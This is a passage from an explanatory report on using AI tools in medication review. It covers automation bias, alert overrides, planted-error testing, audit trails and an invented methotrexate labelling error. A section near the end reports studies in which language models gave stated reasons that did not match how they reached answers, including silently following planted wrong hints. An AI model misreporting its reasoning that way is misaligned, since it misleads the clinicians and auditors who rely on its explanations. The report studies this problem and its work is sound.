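| Appropriate prescriptions passed | 142 of 151 (94%) | 146 of 151 (97%) | 136 of 151 (90%) |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes | – |

These results are much better than those in Singapore, but the task was easier. The typical prescription had two drugs, compared with 13 for the fictional inpatients, and most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis. The sample had no dangerous interactions, and the tool had no access to allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines. More experienced pharmacists would probably have gained less from it.

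The pharmacists dismissed ten of the tool's 15 false alarms and accepted five. The senior panel later re-examined the prescriptions that it had passed but a reviewer or the tool had flagged, and reclassified three as inappropriate. All three must have been among the five accepted alarms, because those were the only prescriptions that the aided pharmacists had rejected but the panel had originally passed. That leaves two alarms that the pharmacists wrongly accepted. However, the panel was no longer blinded when it reclassified the three prescriptions.

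The study could not test what happens when the tool misses an inappropriate prescription, because it flagged every one. The pharmacists objected to none of the 136 prescriptions it left unflagged. Working alone, they had objected to nine prescriptions that the panel considered appropriate. Fewer needless objections are welcome, but the pharmacists would also have objected less if they had stopped reading unflagged prescriptions closely. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists might do this, and they recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

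### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by cancelling a safe drug because of a false alert. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in an experiment that predates LLMs. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug clearly unsafe for that patient. In a third of the cases, the software warned about the unsafe drug. In another third, it missed that drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. In the rest, it gave no warnings, and the students knew it was not checking.

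| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. Even so, they did much worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases changed the effect significantly, so being busy does not seem to explain it.

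The experiment probably overstates how dangerous it is for the software to miss an error without also raising a false alert. Each faulty case included both, and some students may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the alert. The students were also inexperienced, and no real patient was at risk.

The figures also give a rough estimate of the share of errors a tool must flag before it helps. Suppose it flags a share *q* of errors and prescribers behave as these students did, missing 8.3% of flagged errors and 77.8% of unflagged ones. They will miss fewer errors in total than the 49.1% they miss without alerts if *q* is above (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3), or about 41%. A tool that flagged 90% of errors would reduce the share missed to about 15%, and about half of those would be errors it had failed to flag. A tool can therefore prevent many errors overall while making prescribers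 worse at finding the ones it doesn't flag.

### Trials with faulty LLM advice

More recent trials have measured the same tendency by planting errors in LLM advice, though for diagnosis rather than medicines. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to spot their errors. Each physician had six cases and could consult or ignore the LLM's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

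Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, according to AI-Rx, while those given flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower. If their performance on the other three cases was unaffected, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed suggestions.

Training therefore did not protect these physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that LLM support may help more when clinicians are trained to use it. Both could be true, since training might help clinicians get more from good advice without making them much better at recognising bad advice.

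In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As a warning, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the ratings of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, but the trial could not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light would also be green for a wrong recommendation if all three LLMs shared ChatGPT's mistake.

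Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real products may be wrong less often, so these figures show how people can respond to bad advice rather than how often it will mislead them.

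Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing the patient. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake, because the researchers did not plant any.

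### Why clinicians override alerts

Automation bias makes clinicians trust software too much, but frequent alerts can make them trust it too little. Prescribing software typically interrupts the doctor with a warning, and she must either change the order or override the warning. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These figures are old, but Ong and colleagues still cite rates as high as 95%.

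An override rate does not measure how many overrides were mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant. A doctor who overrides exactly those 90 makes no mistakes, but one who overrides 90 at random will dismiss about nine of the ten that matter.

Many alerts have little to do with safety. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, doctors at one hospital considered 35 types. They found the most problematic to be a notice that it was too late in the day for a pharmacist to check the prescription, followed by a warning that the hospital would receive less money for prescriptions with more than seven drugs. The hospital removed two types of alert that it judged unimportant for safety.

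As with the NHS flags, a smaller share of alerts is correct when problems are rarer. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of their tool's alerts that are correct would fall from about 80% to about 35% if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate instead of 29%. A pharmacist who learned to dismiss most of those alerts would be acting sensibly, but she would also be more likely to dismiss a correct one.

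### What the reviewer's attention is worth

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. Two errors will reach patients if reviewers catch 90% of them, and ten will if reviewers catch 50%.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Left if reviewers catch 90% | Left if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 10 | 50 |
| 20 (2%) | 2 | 10 |
| 5 (0.5%) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A hospital could replace a tool that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time and see no benefit. If reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, ten errors per 1,000 outputs get through with either tool. Reviewers have some reason to relax, because they now see an error once in 50 outputs instead of once in ten.

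A catch rate of 50% falls between the rates measured in two studies. Unaided pharmacists caught 55% of inappropriate prescriptions in the study by Liu and colleagues, while students who received incorrect alerts caught only 22% of the unsafe drugs in the study by Lyell and colleagues. At the lower rate, about 16 of the 20 errors would remain. The tasks differ too much for any of these figures to apply directly to another tool, so a hospital has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

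### Judging before or after seeing the output

The most obvious protection against anchoring is for the clinician to decide before seeing the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to give their own analysis of each case either before or after seeing a GPT-4 system's analysis. In both groups, the system then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed.

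Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians with conventional resources alone scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. These results don't show which order is better with a less reliable tool. The AI alone scored 87%, so its influence usually helped, and the researchers did not plant any errors.

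Among the physicians who judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. If they had seen the AI's answer from the start, nobody could have identified those 12 cases, because there would have been no earlier scores for comparison.

The trial also found that physicians' answers anchored the AI's. When physicians went first, the AI had access to their answers, and its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A pharmacy that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the AI before the pharmacist starts, without her notes, and hide its answer until she has recorded hers.

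Clinicians take longer when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, so this makes most sense for outputs that are dangerous when wrong. A pharmacist might work out a weekly methotrexate dose herself before seeing what the tool extracted, but for a daily vitamin tablet she might just compare the tool's version with the original.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

If an alert gives only a verdict such as "dose too high", the clinician can accept or reject it but has no evidence to check. Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, recommend that an alert show the drug and the event, the sentence it came from, a confidence level and a suggested action. This proposal is untested, and the confidence level is its weakest part because such scores were misleading for prescription directions and translated reports.

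The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. These findings support showing clinicians the original source rather than the model's account of it. If an LLM has misread a kidney test, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake, but a clinician who sees the test result can catch it.

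For a dose alert, the screen could show the prescribed dose, the limit from the drug catalogue and the patient's latest kidney function, with dates. The pharmacist would then draw the conclusion. But people can look at the right information and miss what it means. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which participants opened everything they needed to check the system's advice and still followed wrong advice.

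### Asking for a reason to accept

Prescribing software often asks for a reason only when someone rejects its advice. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students had to give a reason to override an alert but could obey it by just removing the drug. Obeying a false alert therefore took less work than overriding it. This may have contributed to the 64.3% of cases in which students left out the safe drug, though the experiment did not test that.

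A fairer design would require a reason for either choice. Giving the reason has to be quick, or people will type anything to get past it. For an accepted list entry, the pharmacist could click on the sentence that supports it. For an accepted dose alert, she could select the fact that makes the dose wrong, such as poor kidney function. If she can't find a supporting sentence or fact, she has grounds to look again. If the system logs her selections, they would also show later what she relied on. A pharmacist in a hurry could still click the first sentence offered, so the software should not preselect one.

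### Planting known errors

The experiments could measure how often people caught errors because the researchers knew where the errors were. A hospital can do the same by occasionally inserting wrong outputs among real ones. The software must reveal that the error was planted as soon as the reviewer has decided, and must remove it before it can affect an order or a label.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If she catches 18 of 20, her measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If she catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%. A hospital could reach 100 sooner by combining the results of several reviewers, although this would hide differences between them.

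The planted errors should resemble those the tool makes, including hard-to-notice ones such as a plausible but wrong dose or a missing medicine. For a tool that flags problems, the hospital should also include unsafe prescriptions without flags. This would test whether clinicians rely on the absence of a flag, which Liu and colleagues could not measure.

Planting 20 errors in the example's 1,000 outputs doubles the number of errors a reviewer will see. This may keep her alert, but it could also make her catch rate look better than it would be without them. Some staff will see the planted errors as a trap. They may object less if managers use the results to adjust the tool and the workload instead of to discipline people.

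### Limiting the number of checks per hour

If a reviewer's queue grows faster than she can read, her approval becomes a formality. A limit on checks per hour prevents this, but the right number depends on the task. The pharmacists in the study by Liu and colleagues got through about 54 prescriptions an hour with the tool, while the time allowed in Singapore was enough for about five patients an hour. A limit of 20 an hour would be needlessly strict for two-drug outpatient prescriptions and too high to have any effect for complicated inpatients.

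Neither study tested whether accuracy falls as review speed rises. A hospital could test this by planting errors, comparing catch rates in busy and quiet hours, and setting the limit below the speed at which they begin to drop. It also has to decide what happens to outputs above the limit. Holding them for review may delay patients' medicines, while letting them through unchecked means the limit protects only the patients whose outputs were reviewed. Reviewing outputs for the most dangerous drugs first would reduce the harm from either choice.

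### Does checking use up the time saved?

Each of these measures takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the tool. In the example of 1,000 outputs, checking each one for a minute would take almost 17 hours. A pharmacist who caught 90% of the errors would spend about 56 minutes per error found, and one who caught half would spend 100 minutes. The pharmacist might prevent more harm by spending that time talking to patients.

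The evidence on time is mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging before seeing the AI's answer took 57 seconds longer per case than judging after, which was also not significant. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

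Liu and colleagues found the largest time saving, with total review time falling from 496 minutes to 239. They attribute it partly to the tool looking up the package inserts and partly to it directing pharmacists to suspicious prescriptions. The 239 minutes exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the model took per prescription, because it had finished before the pharmacists began.

The pharmacists may have saved some of that time by reading the unflagged prescriptions less carefully. If they had spent the full 2.33 minutes on each of the 136 unflagged prescriptions and 1.12 minutes on each of the 77 flagged ones, the total would have been about 403 minutes. The saving would then be 19% instead of 52%, and even less if flagged prescriptions took longer than average.

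Fully checking one unflagged prescription in ten would be a quicker compromise. It would add about half an hour to the 239 minutes and preserve a saving of around 45%, but it would catch only about a tenth of the errors that the tool misses and the pharmacist overlooks. It would mainly help the hospital estimate how many such errors there are and decide whether the other unflagged prescriptions need checking too.

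## Recording each output and auditing the record

Suppose a pharmacist approves a wrong direction and the patient takes the medicine home. An investigator will want to know what the AI tool received, what it produced and what each staff member did next. People rarely remember one approval among hundreds, so the software has to save these details at the time.

### What to store

According to Zitu and colleagues, a complete audit trail contains the model version, prompts, thresholds and any overrides. Someone investigating a medication error would also need other details, such as the wording on the label. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the health data standards organisation HL7, adds the patient data given to the model, reference material such as treatment guidelines, and the people who reviewed the output. An earlier HL7 draft also lists guardrails and any other software the model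 called.

A medication tool's record should include at least the following.

| What the software saves | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original text, and the text the model received | Whether software changed or cut the text on the way |
| Each source and its date | Whether the tool used an old list, or a source failed to load |
| Versions of the model, prompt, drug database and rules | What changed before the error, and which other outputs it may have affected |
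| The raw output and the displayed output | Whether the model or the software around it made the mistake |
| The guardrails that ran, and their results | Whether a check failed or nobody had written one |
| Who reviewed the output, what they changed and why | Whether a person introduced the error or missed it |
| What reached the patient | Whether anyone corrected the error in time |

### A weekly medicine labelled as daily

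The entry below is invented. In the pharmacy's system, rules tidy the prescriber's text, an LLM extracts the parts of the direction, guardrails check those parts, and software then assembles the label's wording.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and time | No. 20914, 14 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Prescriber's text | MTX 2.5 mg tab, 4 tabs po once/wk. Supply 16 tabs (28 days) |
| Text sent to the model | Methotrexate 2.5 mg tablet, four tablets by mouth once |
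| Sources | Electronic prescription, 14 September 2026. Drug catalogue entry, last changed 2 March 2026, with no frequency listed |
| Versions | Tidying rules 8.2 (installed 11 September), model 3.1, prompt 14, drug catalogue of 7 September, guardrails 5.0 |
| Raw output | Verb: take. Dose: four tablets. Route: by mouth. Frequency: once daily |
| Guardrails | Five ran, and none blocked the output |
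| Displayed output | Take four tablets by mouth once daily |
| Technician 27 | Accepted after 3 seconds, with no changes |
| Pharmacist 8 | Approved after 5 seconds, with no changes. Did not open the prescriber's text |
| Reached the patient | 16 tablets, labelled "Take four tablets by mouth once daily", collected at 16:30 |
| Follow-up | 15 September, 09:10. The patient phoned because her last label said once a week. She had taken one dose. Pharmacist 3 replaced the label and told her to take the next dose on 21 September |

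The investigator reads down the entry to find where the weekly frequency first disappears.

| Where it first disappears | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | Tidying rules |
| Raw output | Model |
| Displayed output | Software that assembles the direction |
| Text after a person's edit | Technician or pharmacist |
| Label | Link to the label printer |

The prescriber wrote "once/wk", but the model received only "once". To confirm the cause, the investigator runs the prescriber's text through both versions of the tidying rules. The old version, 8.1, returns "once per week", but version 8.2, installed three days before the error, drops the letters after the slash.

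Several later steps could have stopped the mistake. The model should have left the frequency blank, but it supplied "daily". The guardrail for missing frequencies then passed the direction because it contained one. Neither staff member compared the direction with the original. The quantity could also have revealed the error, since 16 tablets last four weeks at the weekly dose but only four days at the daily one.

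The investigator can now search for every direction since 11 September that had a slash in the original text, and call any other patients at risk. If the pharmacy had kept only the prescriber's text and the label, she would probably have blamed the model, and a replacement model would have received the same shortened text.

### Why running the model again is not enough

If a pharmacy saves space by keeping only the inputs, running the model again when someone asks a question may not reproduce the original output, because an LLM can give a different answer to the same input. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six LLMs on 150 US medical exam questions, asking each model every question ten times. The share of runs that agreed on an answer averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model.

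The explanations varied far more. Each time, the model also had to name the three to five clinical concepts behind its answer. On average, two runs on the same question shared only about 3% to 14% of all the concepts named in either run. (Two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 11%, because they contain nine different concepts.) Some of this variation may be in wording alone, if the comparison treated "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts. Even so, a second run would often reproduce the answer but rarely the explanation the pharmacist read.

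The original model may also be unavailable, because vendors replace models and withdraw old versions. In the methotrexate case, the version number 8.1 would have been little use if nobody could still run that version. The pharmacy therefore has to save the output itself. It should also keep old copies of anything it controls, such as prompts and rules.

### Standards for marking AI-produced data

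Hospitals and pharmacies exchange data, so a record that one system keeps in its own format may be lost when a prescription moves to another system. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's standard for such exchanges. It divides health records into units called resources, such as a prescription or a laboratory result.

Two FHIR resources, AuditEvent and Provenance, cover most of an audit trail. An AuditEvent records who did what, where, when and why, even if they only read a record. A Provenance resource describes how a piece of data reached its current state. Under HL7's record-keeping standards, systems create an AuditEvent for each record entry, and also a Provenance resource if the content is new or changed. For example, the system would create an AuditEvent if a pharmacist opened the methotrexate direction, and both resources if she corrected it.

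HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, a draft for the next release of FHIR, requires an AuditEvent to include only the type of event, the time of recording, at least one person or system involved, and the system that reported it. Listing the data used is optional. HL7 recommends that any reference to the data point to a specific version. Otherwise, an investigator who followed a link to the patient's medication list might see the current list instead of the one the model received. HL7 also expects several systems to record the same event, because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a problem.

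*AI Transparency on FHIR* applies these resources to AI and adds a label. The guide requires the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on any resource that AI has produced or altered. The label can also mark a single element, such as the frequency in a direction. It does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. Those details belong in a Provenance resource, which HL7 leaves optional. A pharmacy could therefore comply with the guide, and the methotrexate investigator would still learn only that AI was involved.

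The label was optional in an earlier draft, but HL7 made it mandatory after a ballot and added a way to record how certain the AI was. Those certainty values would need testing before anyone relied on them, given how misleading confidence scores were for prescription directions.

A complete Provenance resource for the methotrexate direction would record the AI system and its version, the prompt, the prescription and the pharmacist who approved the result. The guide's list of details omits the raw output, so the pharmacy would have to save it separately. The earlier draft from HL7 warns that recording every step produces a lot of data and may not be justified after a tool's initial use. But the error in the example came from a routine update, which could happen years after the tool's introduction.

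The label also relies on honest and accurate reporting, because HL7 assumes that the system producing the data can identify and declare any AI involvement. If a doctor pastes a chatbot's text into a note, the system may be unable to detect it. The guide does not yet cover HL7's older data formats, and the 2026 version is for trial use.

### Tampering, retention and privacy

An audit trail is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. HL7 says servers generally would not update or delete AuditEvent records. Staff then have to correct a mistake by adding a new entry, which leaves the old one visible. This stops ordinary users from altering entries, but an administrator with direct database access might still be able to.

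Software can make such changes detectable by chaining the entries. It calculates a short code, or hash, from the contents of each entry and the hash of the previous one. If someone later changes "daily" to "weekly" in entry 20914, that entry's hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the hash of entry 20915. An administrator could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the pharmacy should regularly send the latest hash to an outside organisation. The chain cannot establish that an entry was true when it was first recorded.

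How long to keep the record depends partly on the law and partly on how long harm can take to appear. A methotrexate overdose may cause symptoms within days, but an omitted blood-pressure medicine might cause no apparent harm until a stroke years later.

The details that help an investigator also put the patient's privacy at risk. Prompts can contain clinical notes, and even a list of drugs can reveal that someone has HIV. HL7 calls AuditEvents very sensitive and says access to them should be tightly controlled. The pharmacy can store links to the patient's record instead of copies, provided the links lead to the right version. It can also hide names from staff who only need to measure error rates, and reveal them to an investigator when a patient may have been harmed.

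### Different meanings of "auditable"

In Medical Economics' *Why ‘off-the-shelf’ general-purpose LLMs aren’t fit for medication use cases* (2026), Christian Hartman describes auditability as a way to trace how a system reached an output. Hartman is a pharmacist and an executive at Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells drug information. Vendors and researchers use "auditability" for several kinds of tracing, and a product may offer one without the others.

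| What people can trace | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Events | The pharmacy can see that the tidying rules removed "week" |
| The source of each claim | A link from "once daily" would lead to a prescription that says "once/wk" |
| The model's stated reasons | The model might explain that it chose the usual frequency for tablets |
| The training examples and who approved them | The developer could look for mistakes in examples about weekly medicines |

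A person can verify the first two rows. The model's stated reasons are more text it generated, and they can be convincing whether or not they are true. In this case, even an accurate explanation would have missed the original fault, because the model never received the word "week".

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many LLMs write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this reasoning faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They argue that it is often unfaithful. In one example they cite, researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked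 how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Barez and colleagues also estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers based central claims on the assumption that a chain of thought explains the model's decision. This is a rough estimate because an LLM classified the papers from excerpts.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons models gave for their answers affected those answers, using 100 medical exam questions and three leading models of 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the part of the question that supported each one. When the researchers blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

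They then added a false hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B". The models chose the suggested wrong answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. A medication tool might similarly adopt an outdated dose from a copied letter and then give a clinical reason for it. Another attempt to mislead the models, placing the correct answer at B in all the worked examples, had very little effect on what they chose.

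Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the concepts that each model had cited. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21% for questions the model had answered correctly and 40% for those it had got wrong. They suggest that correct answers may come from shortcuts that the model later justifies with plausible clinical language.

Both tests can make reasons look less faithful than they are. If a rash and a fever each point to the same diagnosis, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. A model with several good clues is also more likely to be right, which could explain why correct answers changed less often. Random variation makes reasons look more faithful than they are. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, one model, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in 73% of its repeated runs. If the removal test used the same settings,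 about a quarter of that model's answers might have changed with nothing removed, which is close to the 28% that changed in the test.

Barez and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that hint tests can overstate the problem. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the evidence from Afolabi and colleagues as workshop-scale and limited to multiple-choice questions. It finds no equivalent test on free text or on patients followed over time, which would be closer to a medication review. It also notes that a checklist can verify what an explanation states but not whether the stated reasons caused the answer. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

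The full chain of thought may reveal more than the explanation a user sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search and found mentions of a hint in about 87.5% of models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their visible answers. For gpt-oss-120b, which Normand and colleagues used for NHS medication reviews, the figures were 93% and zero. A mention is not necessarily an acknowledgement that the model relied on the hint. An earlier study cited by Barez and colleagues found that two other models acknowledged such hints only 25% and 39% of the time.

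The reasoning trace is still worth saving if the vendor provides it. An investigator can use it as a lead, for example by checking whether a letter the model mentions contains the wrong dose. She should not record the stated reason as the cause of an error without other evidence.

### SafeMed-R1 and traceable training

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) made training traceable for SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical LLM built on Qwen3-32B. Each clinical training example consists of an exam question, the answer and the reasoning. For each one, the developers recorded how clinicians scored it, edited it and settled disagreements. The developers started with 362,130 examples, which 160 physicians reviewed over two months.

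If the model kept mishandling weekly medicines, its developers could find the relevant training examples, see who approved them and correct any that were wrong. But they could not trace a particular answer to a specific example. Ding and colleagues state that their record covers training and does not link the model's answers to evidence during use. The record also does not cover the much larger body of text used to train Qwen3-32B.

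The amount of work raises doubts about how carefully the physicians reviewed each example. The developers kept 311,088 examples, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians. If the 160 physicians shared this work evenly, each gave about 3,900 approvals, or roughly 90 per working day. Around 94% of the examples received the middle score for the structure of their reasoning, and a similar share received it for completeness. The examples could have been alike, or the reviewers could have settled into giving the same score. The paper also gives the size of the training set as 320,710 elsewhere, without explaining the difference.

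In a small comparison on 30 invented medication cases, experts rated SafeMed-R1's answers higher than those of five junior doctors for medication safety and found no significant difference in medical correctness. This doesn't establish that traceability made the model safer, because the same training examples would presumably have produced the same model even if the developers had discarded the reviewers' names and scores.

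### Random samples and the rule of three

To estimate how often a tool is wrong, an auditor should check a random sample of its outputs, including those that nobody questioned. If the auditor finds no errors, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose a share *p* of outputs are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

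(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

| Outputs checked with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow in 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

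Checking 300 directions without finding an error is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A busy pharmacy could still send out hundreds of wrong labels a year at that rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor has to check 3,000 directions without finding an error. If the auditor finds one error among 300, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she notices only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). An auditor who catches half the errors and finds none in 300 outputs has shown only that the rate is below about 2%. The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten entries from one patient's medication list can all be wrong for the same reason, so an auditor checking such lists should sample patients and count each list as one case.

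### High-risk drugs, abstentions and overrides

A random sample may miss the most dangerous drugs. If one direction in 1,000 is for methotrexate, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none. The pharmacy should take extra samples of directions for drugs such as methotrexate, insulin and blood thinners, or check every direction for them if there are few enough.

An audit that takes extra samples of directions for high-risk drugs should report those results separately. Suppose these directions make up 2% of the total and 5% of them are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.59%. An auditor who checked 300 directions from each group and combined the results would expect an error rate of 2.75%, because half of the sample came from the high-risk drugs.

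Abstentions need a separate review because a sample of completed outputs excludes them. The auditor should check whether the tool needed to abstain and whether the person who took over got the direction right. A sudden rise in abstentions may mean that a catalogue has lost data or that a prescriber's system has started sending text in a new format.

When a pharmacist overrides the tool's output, the tool, the pharmacist or both are probably wrong, so reviewing a small number of overrides can reveal many faults. Overrides can't be used to calculate the tool's error rate, because they leave out every error that the pharmacist accepted. If overrides fall, the tool may have improved or pharmacists may have stopped checking its output. Auditing a random sample of outputs can help show which has happened.

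### Testing again after each change

Hartman warns that a model may behave differently after an update or in a new clinical setting. The same is true of every other part of the system. In the methotrexate case, the fault was in the tidying rules. The model, prompt and guardrails had not changed, so a pharmacy that retested only after model updates would have missed it.

An audit of one version is weak evidence about the next, so the count of correct directions should restart at zero after an update, even if the previous 3,000 were all correct. If the drug database changes every week, checking another 3,000 by hand each time would be impractical, and the pharmacy needs a quicker test for routine updates.

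Stored inputs let the pharmacy test an update before installing it. The pharmacy can run 10,000 past directions through the old and new versions and have a pharmacist read only those whose outputs differ. Some may differ because of the model's random variation, so it helps to run the old version twice and see how many outputs change anyway. This comparison cannot find errors that both versions make. To find those, the pharmacy also needs a set of cases with known correct answers, including some the pharmacy itself once got wrong.

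The test cases should contain several wordings of the same direction, such as "once/wk", "weekly" and "every Monday". When Bolla and colleagues reworded exam questions, the models kept their original answers in 49% to 90% of cases. The researchers used one of the tested LLMs to reword the questions, so some answers may have changed because the meaning did. Wording matters at least as much in prescriptions, where a slash turned a weekly dose into a daily one.

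If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor may change it without telling the pharmacy. Running the same small set of cases through the model every day would help detect such changes.

### How audits fail

A pharmacy has to check its saved records to learn from them. On the evening of 14 September, the invented pharmacy already had the information it needed to find the methotrexate error. A nightly program could have compared the number of tablets supplied with the dose and frequency, and flagged any direction that would use up the supply too early. Some records need a person to review them, and the pharmacy has to give that person the time to read them and the authority to stop the tool.

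Seeing the tool's output first can also bias auditors, as it seems to have biased the clinician in the NHS study. An auditor who has already read the tool's "once daily" may read the prescriber's text less carefully. A better method would be to show her only the prescriber's text, have her write the direction, and let software compare her version with the tool's. This takes longer, so the pharmacy could do it for part of the sample and check whether the measured error rate is higher there than in the rest.

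A second LLM would be a cheaper auditor, but its agreement with the first is limited evidence that an output is sound. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, two of the models gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. The second model's reasons may therefore reveal very little about how the first reached its answer. The two models could also make the same mistake, which a person would then have to find.

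Near misses often go unrecorded. Filing a report takes time, and staff may fear that a manager will blame them or a colleague. If a technician changes an incorrect "daily" to "weekly" without reporting it, that patient is protected, but the next one may get the same error. The software should therefore save each correction automatically and ask for a brief reason.

Voluntary reports are also hard to interpret because their number depends partly on how willing staff are to report. If staff report one near miss in ten, 100 near misses produce ten reports. If they later report three in ten, the same number of near misses produces 30 reports, and the tool seems three times as dangerous. A manager who criticised staff for the increase could reduce the number of reports without preventing any errors.

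## Renewing prescriptions without a clinician: the Utah pilot

Utah and the company Doctronic are testing whether an AI system can decide on its own to renew a prescription for a medicine the patient already takes. Limits on what the system may renew, and later reviews of a sample of its work, would replace a clinician's approval of each prescription. But about seven months after the pilot began, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

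### From request to pharmacy

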